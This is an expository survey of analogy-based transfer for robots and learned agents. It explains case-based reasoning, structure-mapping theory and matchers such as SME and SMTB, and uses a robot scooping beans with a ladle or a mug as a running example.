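# Analogy-based transfer in robots and learned agents: acting and predicting from remembered situations

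## What it means to act by analogy with a remembered situation

Analogy-based transfer means using a remembered situation to deal with a similar one. The remembered situation supplies information the present one lacks, such as which action worked or what happened afterwards. Psychologists were modelling this ability in people by the 1970s. Researchers in artificial intelligence have built it into programs since the 1980s and, more recently, into robots. Roboticists want it because nobody can show a robot every kitchen it will work in. Collecting examples is also slow, since a person usually has to perform or guide each one.

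Suppose a person guides a robot's arm to dip a ladle into a pot of dried beans, lift it, and tip the beans into a bowl. The robot records the movement and the positions of the objects. A week later somebody asks for beans again, but the ladle is gone and only a mug is on the counter. Nothing the robot has recorded about scooping involves a mug, though a person would pick up the mug without noticing a problem.

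The robot's record of what was there, what the arm did and what happened is an *episode*. It is also a *demonstration*, a recorded example of a person or a guided robot doing a task. The situation with the ladle is the *base* of the analogy (robotics papers often call it the "source"), and the situation with the mug is the *target*. A *mapping* pairs the parts and relations of the base one to one with those of the target, for instance the ladle's bowl with the hollow of the mug. Once these are paired, a statement that was true of the base becomes a *candidate inference* about the target, such as that the beans will stay in the mug if it goes in under them and comes up level.

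Only some likenesses are worth mapping. *Structure-Mapping* (Gentner, 1983), which gave the best-known theory of analogy its name, separates attributes, which describe one thing ("x is large"), from relations, which connect two or more ("x collides with y"). A battery is like a reservoir because both store energy and release it to drive something else. Both also tend to be cylindrical, but this adds nothing to the analogy. *Surface similarity* is likeness in appearance or object type, and *relational similarity* is likeness in how the parts are related, whatever they look like. Suppose a slotted spoon hangs beside the mug. It has the ladle's long steel handle and shallow bowl, but it is useless if its slots are wider than the beans. The mug looks less like the ladle but works, because its walls would hold the beans from below and from the sides, as the ladle's did. In Gentner's scheme, a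 second ladle would be literally similar to the first because they share both attributes and relations, while the slotted spoon is close to a "mere appearance match". The mug is an analogy, though not a pure one, since it also has a handle and a hollow. Gentner places literal similarity and analogy on a continuum.

### From the ladle to the mug in seven steps

To apply an episode with the ladle to the mug, a robot has to store the episode, retrieve it, map it to the new situation, draw inferences from it, predict or simulate the result, adapt the motion, and act. Few systems do all seven steps. Often a person does one or two of them, which is easy to overlook when reading a success rate.

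What a robot stores about a situation limits how it can use that memory later. *Case-Based Skill Transfer in Robotic Agents* (Fitzgerald, 2015) describes a robot that records four things about each demonstration: the movement, where each segment of the movement ended relative to the objects, what the objects were, and where they were. The movement is cut into segments such as scoop, move to target and pour, and stored in a form that can regenerate a motion of the same shape between new end points. This record is enough to repeat a scoop after somebody moves the pot. But it doesn't include forces or explain why the food stayed in the scoop, and a robot facing a mug would need some information of this kind.

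Retrieval can return the wrong episode. Our robot may also remember putting mugs away in a cupboard, and if it searches by appearance in a scene with a mug, it will retrieve that memory. People make the same mistake. Gentner (2025), in the encyclopedia entry *Analogy*, reports an experiment by Trench and Minervino in which participants had to argue for a course of action and could draw on popular films they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. When the scenario resembled the film on the surface, 70% used it, compared with only 30% when the surface likeness was low. Fitzgerald's robot did not have this problem because a person gave it the right demonstration.

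Mapping a ladle onto a mug requires working out which part of the mug should scoop. Their handles have little in common beyond the name, and any point on the mug's round rim could serve as the scooping edge. *FUNCTO* (Tang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that learns to use a tool from one video of a person. It reduces each tool to a grasp point, a centre point and a "function point" where the tool meets its target. A mug has several possible function points for pouring, at the front of the rim and at its sides, but the system can imitate only the one in the video.

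An inference can be wrong even when the mapping is right. With the ladle, the robot's gripper stayed clear of the beans. Because nothing marks this as a consequence of the long handle, the robot also infers it for the mug, where it is false. Gentner stresses that analogy is inductive and does not guarantee true conclusions. Candidate inferences have to be structurally consistent, must not contradict what is already known about the target, and in a task should bear on the goal. The inference about the gripper fails the second requirement, but the robot can detect this only if its description of the mug includes the length of the handle.

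Before moving, the robot can predict what would happen, either coarsely, with states such as "the level in the pot falls" (qualitative simulation), or numerically in a *physics simulator*, a program that computes how modelled objects move and collide. *MimicFunc* (Tang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up to FUNCTO, uses a simpler check. It draws the tool in its planned pose beside the target and uses a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text, to check whether the pose would work. If it wouldn't, the model looks for the faulty part of the alignment and the system samples alternatives around it. A still image can show that the mug's rim is below the surface of the beans, but not that the beans will slide out on the way up, which a simulator could predict given decent guesses about friction and the shape of a bean.

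Adapting the motion means changing what the arm does so that the tool does the same thing as before. In Fitzgerald's example, the robot's hand must start higher above the pasta bowl when the scoop is larger. With a mug, the hand must go lower, probably at another angle. FUNCTO first copies the tilt of the demonstrated tool. If the video showed a mug and the robot is using a teapot, that tilt is too small. FUNCTO then draws seven versions, rotated by up to 45 degrees either way, and the vision-language model picks one.

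According to Tang and colleagues, most of FUNCTO's failures happened during the motion, when the tool flipped or slid in the gripper or hit the target unexpectedly. Errors in matching the parts of the tools mattered less. The system plans its whole motion in advance and does not correct it on the way, so a slip usually ends the attempt. These results do not show that the earlier steps are solved, because the task description names the tool, the target and the function, and the experimenters had already picked tools that could do the job. The system did not have to find the right memory or recognize that a mug can scoop.

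### Keeping episodes or absorbing them

A robot can store past episodes and consult them, or it can use them to train a neural network, which adjusts the network's numerical weights.

Acting by analogy with a remembered situation has a long history under the name of case-based reasoning. *Case-Based Reasoning* (Aamodt and Plaza, 1994) defines it as solving a new problem by remembering a similar one and reusing what was known about it. Its opening example is a physician whose patient reminds him of another he saw two weeks before, because of similar symptoms and not hair colour. A case-based program identifies the problem, finds a similar past case, uses it to suggest a solution, evaluates the suggestion, and stores the new experience. A robot that succeeds with a mug, for example, can store that episode and use it to make a later, similar problem easier. The program also stores failures and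 the reasons for them, so that it can avoid repeating them. Unlike simpler methods that copy the answer of the nearest stored example, typical case-based systems also modify the old solution to fit the new problem.

Absorbing works through training, which usually produces a *policy*, the rule or network that turns what an agent observes into its next action. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) writes it as $\pi(a \mid o^n, l)$. Given $n$ recent camera images $o$ and a language instruction $l$, the policy yields a probability for each possible action $a$. Training can also produce a *world model*, which predicts future observations, often given a proposed action. For the beans, a policy would output arm commands, and a world model might output an image of the pot after a proposed scoop. In either case the demonstrations can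 be discarded once training ends. The afternoon with the ladle then remains only as slight changes to a very large number of weights, and it can't be retrieved from them.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning for Robots*, a survey, put both routes into one expression:

$$A_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t, C_t)$$

Here $A_t$ is the next block of actions, $h_t$ is what the robot has seen and done in the current attempt, $C_t$ is any further evidence supplied to it, such as a stored demonstration, and $\theta$ denotes the weights. Fine-tuning, which is further training on the new task, changes $\theta$, whereas consulting an episode changes $C_t$ but not $\theta$. In principle, this difference is easy to test by removing the episode, keeping everything else fixed, and seeing whether the robot behaves differently.

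Many current systems combine memory with training. FUNCTO works from a single video, but it interprets that video with large pretrained networks. Tang and colleagues compared it with several policies, each trained on 50 demonstrations per function. On scooping, FUNCTO and the best of these policies both succeeded in 7 of 10 trials with the tool from the demonstrations. With four other tools, FUNCTO succeeded in 31 of 40 trials and the trained policy in 19 of 40. Explicit matching of parts had an advantage here, but the comparison does not separate the effect of memory from that of training, because FUNCTO used a vision-language model and the trained policy did not.

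The two routes came from different fields. Gentner proposed her theory in psychology in 1983, and a program that implements it, the Structure-Mapping Engine, followed later in the 1980s. Case-based reasoning began with Roger Schank's work on memory and reminding, published in 1982. Aamodt and Plaza consider CYRUS its first system. Janet Kolodner built it in Schank's group at Yale to answer questions about the travels and meetings of Cyrus Vance, a former US Secretary of State. Systems for law, medicine and technical diagnosis followed, and the first European workshop, in 1993, drew about 120 people. Researchers in case-based reasoning mostly worked within one domain, while those studying analogy looked for matches between domains. Research on robots that learn from demonstrations developed largely apart from both. In 2015 Fitzgerald knew of no work that used stored cases to transfer demonstrated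 tasks to new settings. From about 2017 researchers trained networks that take a demonstration as an input, and interest has since grown rapidly. Of the 412 works that Huang and colleagues list, 197 first appeared in the first nine months of 2026.

### Kinds of change

An unfamiliar situation can be anything from a pot that has moved ten centimetres to a task nobody has shown the robot. We can distinguish five kinds of change, in rough order of difficulty.

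| Kind of change | With the beans | What the old episode still supplies |
|---|---|---|
| New position | The same ladle, with the pot on another burner | Everything except the coordinates |
| New object of the same kind | A deeper ladle with a shorter handle | The shape of the motion, with new distances and angles |
| New kind of object | The mug | Which part does which job; grasp, tilt and hand height need working out |
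| New task relation | Skimming foam off the top of cooking beans | The pot and the tool, but a different motion |
| New physical domain | Lifting spilled steel screws with a magnet | An outline: reach the load, hold it, carry it, let go |

The order follows how much of the episode stays the same, and robotics experiments use a similar order for the easier kinds. FUNCTO's tests cover a demonstrated tool in a new place, a different tool of the same category, and a tool of another category with the same function. Across five functions, the system succeeded in 84% of trials with the demonstrated tools and 79.5% with the others. Fitzgerald's sequence goes from displaced objects to replaced objects to "new object relations", and its hardest case is the larger scoop. In the table, that scoop is only a new object of the same kind, but it already requires a new relation between hand and bowl.

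So the ranks overlap, and size alone can shift a task from one to another. In *SCOOP'D* (2025), which uses a real robot arm with a ladle attached, the same cookie counts as an easier or a harder target depending on the ladle. Some changes don't fit the ranking at all. Gao and colleagues distinguish 22 kinds of change, sorted by whether they alter what the camera sees, what the instruction requires, or what a competent robot would have to do. In 885 trials with three openly available policies, changes to appearance alone were generally easier than changes that called for new behaviour. Moving the camera was the exception, because it seriously hurt performance even though it calls for no new behaviour. Training one of the policies on much more varied robot data helped with several kinds of change, but brought no significant gain on moved cameras or on objects of altered size and shape. These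 models date from 2024, and a newer proprietary one did better in the same paper's second study, so the ranking of difficulties matters more here than the scores.

There is less evidence about the harder kinds of transfer. *Robotic Manipulation via Imitation Learning* (2025), a survey, separates robustness within a task from the ability to recombine old skills into a new one, as when a robot must stack a bowl and a plate although the verb "stack" never occurred in its training. The survey calls generalization unresolved even within a task. The classic examples in the psychology of analogy involve transfer to a new physical domain, such as Gentner's comparison of heat leaving a warm house with water leaving a punctured vessel. Robots have hardly attempted this kind of transfer.

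A system works *outside its training cases* if it works on something that differs from its training data in a stated way (position, object, category, task or physical conditions). Huang and colleagues point out that an object can be new relative to the demonstration without being new relative to training. The mug is new to a robot whose only scooping episode involves a ladle, but hardly new to an image network trained on a large share of the photographs on the internet. FUNCTO's 79.5% therefore measures transfer beyond one video, not how far its tools were from anything its pretrained networks had seen.

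## How a past situation is mapped onto a present one

A robot that remembers scooping with a ladle and now sees a mug could match the two situations in many ways. It could pair the ladle's bowl with the mug's hollow, or with the pot, which is also round, open and full of beans. Four objects on each side allow 24 one-to-one pairings, and ten allow more than three million. Almost all are useless, so a mapping program needs a way to rule most out and rank the rest.

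In structure-mapping theory, the mapping depends only on the form of the two descriptions. A description is a set of statements about objects, and it can contain attributes, relations and functions. A function names a quantity, such as PRESSURE(beaker). Relations between objects, such as COLLIDE(x, y), are first-order, while relations between statements, such as CAUSE linking a collision to a breakage, are higher-order.

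*Extending SME to Handle Large-Scale Cognitive Modeling* (Forbus, Ferguson and colleagues, 2017) gives the current version of the theory, which puts four constraints on a mapping. One-to-one correspondence, as before, prevents the ladle's bowl from being matched to both the hollow and the pot. Parallel connectivity means that if two statements correspond, their arguments must correspond too. A robot that pairs HOLDS(bowl, beans) with HOLDS(hollow, beans) must therefore pair bowl with hollow. Without these two constraints, one statement about the bowl could yield several incompatible statements about the new scene.

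Under tiered identicality, a relation normally pairs only with the same relation, but different functions may pair if that lets a larger structure match. PRESSURE can pair with TEMPERATURE in this way, but EATS cannot simply pair with LOVES. IAM, an early rival program, had no such restriction and could align "Fido eats Kibbles" with "John loves New York".

Systematicity is a preference for mappings that align connected systems of relations, especially systems held together by higher-order relations. Gentner illustrates it with Rutherford's comparison of the atom to the solar system. The sun is more massive and hotter than a planet, but only the difference in mass carries over to the nucleus and the electron. Mass, distance, attraction and revolution form a system in which a change in one affects the others, and heat is not part of it. Applying the rule requires no knowledge of physics, provided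 that the description already records these connections.

### Water flow and heat flow, worked through

Falkenhainer, Forbus and Gentner (1989) turned structure-mapping theory into a program, the Structure-Mapping Engine (SME). In their running example, the base is a beaker of water joined by a pipe to a small vial, and the target is a cup of hot coffee joined by a metal bar to an ice cube. The relation FLOW lists, in order, the source, the destination, what flows, and what it flows through.

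| Base: water flow | Target: heat flow |
|---|---|
| GREATER(PRESSURE(beaker), PRESSURE(vial)) | GREATER(TEMPERATURE(coffee), TEMPERATURE(ice cube)) |
| FLOW(beaker, vial, water, pipe) | FLOW(coffee, ice cube, heat, bar) |
| CAUSE(the pressure difference, the flow) | nothing |
| GREATER(DIAMETER(beaker), DIAMETER(vial)) | nothing |
| LIQUID(water), FLAT-TOP(water) | LIQUID(coffee), FLAT-TOP(coffee) |

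The target description contains a temperature difference and a flow of heat, but nothing that links them.

SME first proposes local pairings, called match hypotheses. It pairs statements that use the same relation or attribute, and then pairs their arguments. Matching the two FLOW statements pairs beaker with coffee, vial with ice cube, water with heat, and pipe with bar. The pressure and diameter comparisons each pair with the temperature comparison, because all three use GREATER. SME also pairs water with coffee, because both have the attributes LIQUID and FLAT-TOP. This gives 14 hypotheses, some of which contradict each other. SME does not propose pairing the beaker with heat, because they never fill the same argument position in matched statements.

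Next, SME discards any hypothesis whose arguments fail to match and marks those that cannot belong to the same mapping. It then combines each topmost match with everything beneath it into a kernel, a small, internally consistent mapping. The example has five kernels: the pressure comparison, the diameter comparison, the flow, the liquid match and the flat-top match.

Although water and coffee are both liquids, pairing them breaks the analogy. Water can then no longer pair with heat, so FLOW cannot match FLOW, and coffee can no longer pair with the beaker, so neither GREATER comparison can match. Only the two attributes still match, since water and coffee are both liquids and both have a flat top.

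SME uses scores to steer away from this result. Each match hypothesis gets a local score and adds to the scores of the matches between its arguments. The match between beaker and coffee therefore gains from both the flow and the pressure comparison. Deeply nested structures score higher than isolated matches, which is how the program implements systematicity. A kernel's structural evaluation score is the sum of the scores of its matches.

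SME then merges kernels greedily, starting with the best one and adding the next best compatible one until no more fit. The current version first merges kernels that sit under the same statement in the base. The pressure difference and the flow both sit under CAUSE, so they are combined before the diameter kernel is considered. By then the temperature comparison is already matched to the pressure comparison, so the diameters are left out. Falkenhainer and colleagues note that if the two hot objects differed in specific heat and not in temperature, diameter would enter the mapping, because a container's width affects its capacity.

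Last come the candidate inferences. SME looks for a topmost statement in the base that has no partner although some of its parts do. CAUSE is such a statement. SME copies it into the target and replaces each part with its partner:

CAUSE(GREATER(TEMPERATURE(coffee), TEMPERATURE(ice cube)), FLOW(coffee, ice cube, heat, bar))

Heat flows from the coffee to the ice cube because the coffee is hotter, but the description of the coffee did not include this explanation.

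This procedure does not check whether an inference is true. In the current version, the same rule should also copy over LIQUID(water) and FLAT-TOP(water), since water now has a partner, and suggest that heat is a liquid with a flat top. When a part has no partner, SME inserts a placeholder meaning "something like" the original. For example, when Forbus and colleagues compare a block on a spring with a pendulum, one inference is that the Earth is made of something like steel. They add that caloric, the fluid once thought to carry heat, entered science as this kind of placeholder.

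The current version of SME computes two numbers for each inference to sort good ones from bad. Support measures how much matched structure the inference rests on, and extrapolation is the share of the inference that lies outside the mapping. The inference about the cause does well on both, because both its arguments match in full and only CAUSE is new. The idea that heat is a liquid has little support because it rests on a single pairing. Neither number can be used to detect an error in the base, and SME would handle CAUSE the same way if somebody had written it there by mistake.

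### From small examples to large ones

The 1989 program built every consistent mapping, which in the worst case takes an amount of computation that grows factorially with the number of kernels. Greedy merging replaced this exhaustive search and found the same best mapping in 52 of 56 test analogies. It can fail when several large kernels conflict, or when one large kernel excludes many small ones that would together outweigh it. As a partial safeguard, SME can return up to three mappings if the alternatives score within 20% of the best.

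Forbus and colleagues also changed SME so that it could work inside larger programs. It can extend a mapping as new facts arrive, which would suit a robot that learns more about the mug by picking it up. A larger program can also force or forbid a particular pairing, for example when a teacher has said that water pressure corresponds to voltage. Certain common symbols, such as equals signs, no longer start a match by themselves. Without this rule, every equation in thermodynamics problems could match every other, and the number of match hypotheses nearly triples.

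The 1989 version of SME had separate rules for analogy and for ordinary similarity, so someone had to choose between them in advance. SME now tries to match attributes and relations together, and the result determines whether the comparison counts as an analogy. A robot comparing a ladle with a mug couldn't make that choice in advance, because it can't know beforehand whether the two are alike in appearance or in relations.

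### SMTB: assigning items one at a time

Weitekamp and MacLellan (2026), in *SMTB*, describe a different matcher, which they built for programs that simulate students. SME pairs whole groups of statements, whereas SMTB pairs one item at a time. An item can be an object, such as the beaker, or a statement, such as the pressure comparison. In slightly simplified notation, SMTB looks for the mapping $M$ with the highest score

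$$S(M) = \sum_i e_{i,M(i)} + \sum_{k \text{ consistent with } M} \phi_k$$

Here $M(i)$ is the target item paired with base item $i$, and $e_{i,M(i)}$ is the weight of that pairing. Each $k$ is a possible match between two statements. Its weight $\phi_k$ counts only if the mapping pairs all the items involved, and the formula has no term that rewards depth.

The difficulty is choosing the first pairings, when it isn't yet clear which statements will end up matching. SMTB estimates an upper bound on what each pairing could contribute. The simplest way is to split the weight of every statement match evenly among its $n_k$ items and credit a pairing with its share of every match it could take part in:

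$$h_{\text{naive}}(i,j) = e_{i,j} + \sum_{k \text{ using } i \to j} \frac{\phi_k}{n_k}$$

On the water example, this scoring again ranks a wrong pairing first. Water with coffee gets 2.00, while each pairing in the correct mapping gets 1.67, so a program that always takes the highest score would start by matching water to coffee.

The simple bound also adds up matches that cannot all hold at once. Weitekamp and MacLellan give an abstract case in which item 0 could pair with item 5 or item 10. Four possible statement matches support item 5, each worth a third of a point, for a total of 4/3. At most two of them can hold at once, so the real value is 2/3. Three matches support item 10, also worth a third each, and all three can hold, for a total of 1. The simple bound therefore picks item 5, although item 10 is the correct choice.

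The tighter bound looks one step ahead. For a candidate pairing, SMTB builds a table $D$ whose entry $D_{u,v}$ is the credit that depends on later pairing $u$ with $v$. Since $u$ can have only one partner, only the largest entry in its row should count, and the same goes for each column:

$$h_{\text{tight}}(i,j) = \min\Big(\sum_u \max_v D_{u,v},\ \sum_v \max_u D_{u,v}\Big)$$

In the abstract case this gives exactly 2/3 and 1. It probably helps less with water and coffee, because being liquid and having a flat top do not compete with each other. SMTB has two other features that should help there. It can try several starting pairs, and it can add a bonus for pairs whose neighbours, and neighbours' neighbours, also match. The bonus shrinks as the mapping fills up.

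Weitekamp and MacLellan ran SMTB and version 4 of SME on 5,845 pairs of descriptions from earlier SME research. SME took 70.95 seconds for the whole set, while SMTB took 8.63 seconds with three starting choices and a neighbourhood of three steps. Both ran on one thread of the same machine, but SME ran in Lisp and SMTB in C++, so some of the gap may come from the programming language.

Mapping quality is harder to compare, because each program maximizes its own score. The table shows how SMTB's mappings, with the same settings, scored relative to SME's on both programs' scales. Before scoring on SME's scale, Weitekamp and MacLellan removed any pairings that SME's kernels would have forbidden.

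| Descriptions | Pairs | Average depth of nesting | Change on SMTB's score | Change on SME's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics exam problems | 1,137 | 7.1 | +48.5% | +41.9% |
| Moral dilemmas | 420 | 4.0 | +3.4% | +1.4% |
| Geometric analogies | 873 | 1.4 | +0.8% | −0.9% |
| Odd-one-out images | 3,411 | 1.5 | +0.5% | −1.1% |
| Thermodynamics problems | 4 | 7.5 | +5.9% | 0.0% |

Nearly all of the gain comes from the physics problems, where SMTB paired an average of 20.1 objects and SME paired 13.5. The two programs are about equal on small descriptions, which fits the good results that greedy merging had on its 56 early examples. The gap on the physics problems suggests that SME misses a lot once descriptions grow past a hundred or so items. The tighter bound seems to explain only a small part of this gap, because a baseline that solved one standard assignment problem using the simple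 bound did only slightly worse than SMTB and also beat SME.

A higher score need not mean better inferences, and the comparison did not test whether SMTB's mappings would help a program solve more of the physics problems. Forbus and colleagues had already raised a related objection to another program that used fragments of kernels to find higher-scoring mappings, arguing that such fragments can still produce inconsistent inferences. Removing the pairings that SME forbids handles cases where statements match but their parts do not. It doesn't obviously handle cases where the parts match but the statement containing them has been dropped, which an item-by-item matcher can easily produce.

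### Whether depth deserves extra credit

SME also fails on some small problems. Weitekamp and MacLellan want a simulated student to compare two lines of a worked solution, $4x + 1 = 3^2$ and $4x + 1 = 9$, and notice that only the right-hand side has changed. Written as nested statements, both lines are an EQUAL with an ADD on the left, but the first has a power containing 3 and 2 on the right, while the second has only the number 9. SME matches the left-hand sides. It cannot match the two EQUALs, because everything nested inside a kernel must have a partner, and the 3 and the 2 have none. It therefore misses that $3^2$ and 9 occupy the same place. SMTB can match the two EQUALs and pair the power with the 9 if its settings allow such loose matches.

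Weitekamp and MacLellan argue that pairings like this break an assumption of SME but leave the theory's main constraints intact. However, this pairing seems to violate one of those constraints, parallel connectivity, which requires the arguments of matching statements to match. The arguments of the power have nothing to match. The example is a better argument for relaxing the constraint when the aim is to find what changed. The strict version is safer for carrying a conclusion from one situation to another.

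More broadly, they object to the preference for higher-order relations, which many descriptions lack. Languages for automated planning typically use flat statements such as ON(mug, counter), so every kernel is a single match and SME has nothing to guide its merging. A robot that describes its kitchen this way would get little from systematicity as SME implements it. A relation's order can also depend arbitrarily on notation. FATHER(fred, pops) and PARENT(fred, pops) are both first-order, although a reasoner could derive the first from the second plus the fact that Pops is a man. Where relations form a cycle, "higher" has no clear meaning. Weitekamp and MacLellan conclude that being connected by some relation, nested or not, should be enough.

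Gentner proposed a preference for mapping deeply nested structure, since causal knowledge usually takes that form. She supported this with examples like comparing a warm house in winter to a vessel of water. Knowing that the vessel will leak if punctured is more useful for thinking about heat loss than knowing that it has a lid. Gentner did not build a direct search for causes into the theory, because analogies can also be about other things, such as spatial layout.

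But in her notation the statement about the leak contains five predicates and the one about the lid contains three. The leak statement is therefore larger as well as deeper, and a matcher that simply preferred larger connected systems would choose it too. Such a matcher would likewise choose mass over heat in the solar system, because mass is connected to more. Some of the psychological evidence has the same problem. Forbus and colleagues cite experiments in which people preferred analogies that shared higher-order relations to otherwise identical matches, but adding a higher-order relation also makes the shared system larger and more connected. Weitekamp and MacLellan acknowledge that new experiments would have to separate a preference for depth from a preference for size. Until then, the physics results are a fair argument that a program can find deep mappings without a special reward for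 depth, because deep structures tend to be large.

CAB, a matcher built by Larkey and Love (2003), represents each situation as a network of nodes and links. It strengthens a pairing between two nodes when the nodes in the same position relative to each are also paired. For example, two children may match because their parents do. Nearer connections count for more, and higher-order relations get no extra weight, but CAB still prefers mappings that preserve large systems of relations.

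### Networks that settle, and how people do it

CAB belongs to a family of models that treat mapping as constraint satisfaction. Possible pairings support or weaken one another over many rounds until a stable set remains. The best-known early example is ACME, which Keith Holyoak and Paul Thagard published in 1989. It combined structural consistency with similarity between the paired objects and relevance to the current goal. SME leaves goals to other parts of a system, apart from the forced or forbidden pairings described above. Including goals in the mapping might help a robot that has to empty a pot of beans, since its task determines whether the mug's hollow or its handle matters.

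In ACME, however, other pressures could outweigh structural consistency, and the network sometimes paired one item with several. Forbus and colleagues consider this a serious fault because people avoid such mappings. They also point out that ACME could complete a missing statement only when somebody suggested it, whereas SME produces inferences unprompted. By their account, CAB produces no inferences, which is a large omission for a robot that has to predict what will happen to the beans.

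LISA, by John Hummel and Holyoak, was partly an attempt to show how a brain might map one situation onto another. It links objects to their roles by the timing of activity in a network. This limited it to two or three relations at a time, though a later extension relaxed the limit. The descriptions of situations in Forbus and colleagues' studies contained an average of 16 to 89 relations, depending on the task. The original version of LISA also could not handle higher-order relations. These criticisms come from Forbus and colleagues, who built the competing program SME. The two models had different aims, and SME does not address how neurons could do the mapping.

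Evidence from people supports the general shape of SME's procedure, which first matches the two sides symmetrically and only later projects inferences from one to the other. In one experiment, participants judged metaphors such as "Some suburbs are parasites" and reversed versions such as "Some parasites are suburbs". Without time pressure, they strongly preferred the normal direction. With only 600 milliseconds to respond, they found both directions equally comprehensible, and both more comprehensible than scrambled versions. By 1,200 milliseconds, a preference for the normal direction had appeared.

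SME also predicts that people should be quicker to name a difference between two things when the things are very similar, because the useful differences emerge from a completed alignment. People are quicker to say that two things are different when the things are very dissimilar, which SME can explain because few local matches form and the process can stop early. Sagi, Gentner and Lovett found both effects in 2012.

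People are also drawn to pairing objects by likeness, as in matching water with coffee. According to Gentner, mapping gets harder when objects that look alike play different roles. In CAB, matching names create the first pairings, and relations later override them. Given "Jim loves Betty" and "Cindy loves Bill", it finally pairs Jim with Cindy because both do the loving. When Larkey and Love reduced the influence of distant connections to simulate a smaller working memory, CAB took longer and passed through a stage where it matched the people by role but still matched their genders by likeness.

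## Who supplies the description that gets mapped

In the water and heat example, whoever wrote the descriptions chose to treat heat as an object. FLOW(coffee, ice cube, heat, bar) puts heat in the same position as water, so SME can match the two. The writer could just as sensibly have written COOLS(ice cube, coffee), which doesn't mention heat. The water's FLOW would then have had nothing to match, and SME would have had little basis for matching temperature with pressure rather than with diameter.

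Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) criticised SME and similar programs for relying on choices like this one. They argued that people had shaped the descriptions behind SME's published successes to suit the analogy it was supposed to find. In their view, the hard part of seeing an atom as a solar system is picking out the few facts that line up from everything one knows about both. SME receives those facts and only has to align them. They also rejected the defence that a separate module could later produce the descriptions, because they held that perception is inseparable from the rest of thinking, even in principle.

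Their alternative was Copycat, a program by Melanie Mitchell and Douglas Hofstadter that solves letter puzzles such as "If abc changes to abd, what does aabbcc change to?" Copycat starts from the strings alone. Some of its rules detect groups and alphabetical runs, some generate candidate correspondences, and some generate candidate descriptions of what changed. The rules all take turns, so the program's description of one string depends on the strings it is comparing. It can treat aabbcc as three pairs, which makes the string resemble abc, and answer aabbdd. When it gets stuck, it can discard part of a description and build another.

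Medin and colleagues showed in 1993 that people can also describe the same drawing in two ways, depending on what they compare it with. The drawing showed a creature's hand with three bumps of about the same size and a fourth that was different. People who compared it with a three-pronged hand listed three prongs as a shared feature, and people who compared it with a four-pronged hand listed four.

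Forbus, Gentner and colleagues (1998), in *Analogy just looks like high level perception*, used this experiment in their reply. They agreed that describing and comparing affect each other, but denied that this makes them inseparable. The lungs and heart also depend on each other, yet physiologists have learned a lot by studying them separately. With the hand, a first look might yield only "bumps". A first mapping to the other hand would then suggest that there are three prongs, or four, and a second look could check. This has limits, since nobody can see six prongs on that hand.

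Their main example was PHINEAS, a program that Brian Falkenhainer built around SME in the 1980s. In one run, it received a description of a hot brick cooling in cold water while the water warmed. It had no theory of heat, so it searched its stored examples for similar behaviour and found one in which a flow of liquid evens out two pressures. SME matched the two behaviours and carried the explanation across, which gave PHINEAS a new process with temperature in place of pressure. But a flow of liquid needs a path, and nothing in the brick's description was labelled as one. PHINEAS inferred from background knowledge that a fluid path is a kind of connection and that immersion puts the brick in contact with the water, so the contact could serve as the path. It then simulated its new theory to check that it reproduced the observed temperatures. Falkenhainer called this alternation of matching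 and reasoning the map/analyse cycle.

PHINEAS is good evidence against the claim that a separate matching program can only work on finished descriptions, because it added to its description of the brick in response to a mapping. It is weaker evidence against the complaint about hand-coding, because it started from a tidy account of rising and falling temperatures and people had written its background knowledge.

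Copycat has the same problem. It can match "successor" with "predecessor" only because its designers linked the two concepts and set by hand how easily one may stand in for the other. Forbus and colleagues point out that it cannot store what it has learned, retrieve a past case, or match concepts its designers did not foresee. Its input is also a string of letters, not an image. Forbus and colleagues also had a fair reply to criticism of the size of SME's descriptions. Those descriptions usually contain irrelevant and misleading facts, such as the flat top of the coffee, and in some studies they came from other programs.

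Morrison and Dietrich (1995) had already called the dispute a "mistaken fight" in the subtitle of *Structure-Mapping vs. High-level Perception*. For a robot, at least, much of the dispute is irrelevant. Nobody will write down the facts about the mug for it, so it needs some way to get a description and to revise it when the first one fails to match.

### One thermostat, two roles

Two correct descriptions can fail to match because they are written in different forms. Forbus and colleagues give the example of a red ball, which one person might write as COLOUR(ball) = red and another as RED(ball). Changing a description to improve a match, without making it false, is called rerepresentation.

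Yan and Forbus's *Similarity-based Qualitative Simulation* describes a program that predicts physical behaviour from remembered cases. The program has a general scheme for heating a room, in which a sensor measures the air temperature and a comparator compares it with the dial setting. It is then given a particular room with an ordinary thermostat, which does both jobs.

| Remembered scheme | Thermostat, first description | Thermostat, new description |
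|---|---|---|
| SENSES(sensor, air temperature) | SENSES(thermostat, air temperature) | SENSES(curvature of metal strip, air temperature) |
| COMPARES(comparator, air temperature, set point) | COMPARES(thermostat, air temperature, set point) | COMPARES(angle of metal strip, air temperature, set point) |

With the first description, the thermostat would have to pair with both the sensor and the comparator. SME allows only one-to-one correspondences, so it pairs the thermostat with the sensor and drops the match between the two COMPARES statements. Everything that depends on the comparison then loses its support, including the furnace switching on when the room gets too cold.

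The program treats such a clash as a sign that a description may need changing, and does the same for a hole, where a statement matches except for one missing piece. In either case, it looks in a library of general methods for a suitable change, makes the change, and runs the match again. Here the method splits one thing into parts or aspects. The thermostat contains a strip of two bonded metals that bends as the temperature changes. The curvature of the strip measures the temperature, and the angle between the strip and the dial provides the comparison. Each aspect now has its own counterpart, and the program can use the improved match to predict what the room will do next.

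The repair changes the description and keeps the one-to-one rule. It works only because the program has knowledge of the strip. Without that knowledge, splitting the thermostat into "the thermostat as sensor" and "the thermostat as comparator" would still satisfy the rule but would not explain how the device works.

A careless split can also do harm. Suppose our robot finds the pot and the mug but no bowl, so the mug has to serve as both ladle and dish. If the robot splits the mug into a scooping mug and a serving mug, every part of the old episode has a counterpart, but following the episode would then mean pouring from the mug into itself. The split fails because the mug would have to be in two places at once, whereas the thermostat's two aspects can do their jobs at the same time.

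Yan and Forbus's early prototype tried every suggested change, fell back on the original match if none worked, and did not save improved descriptions for next time. Its library of cases was small, and Yan and Forbus had written the heating system's behaviour by hand.

### From pixels and joint angles to something that can match

A robot records a demonstration as numbers, not as relations such as SENSES(sensor, air temperature). *Abstraction for Analogical Reasoning in Robotic Agents* (Fitzgerald, Thomaz and Goel, 2016) starts from the colour and depth of every point in a camera image and the robot's joint positions at each moment of the movement. Neither includes labels for objects, such as a bowl, or the goal of the task. Two recordings of the same task with the pot in different places may have hardly any numbers in common.

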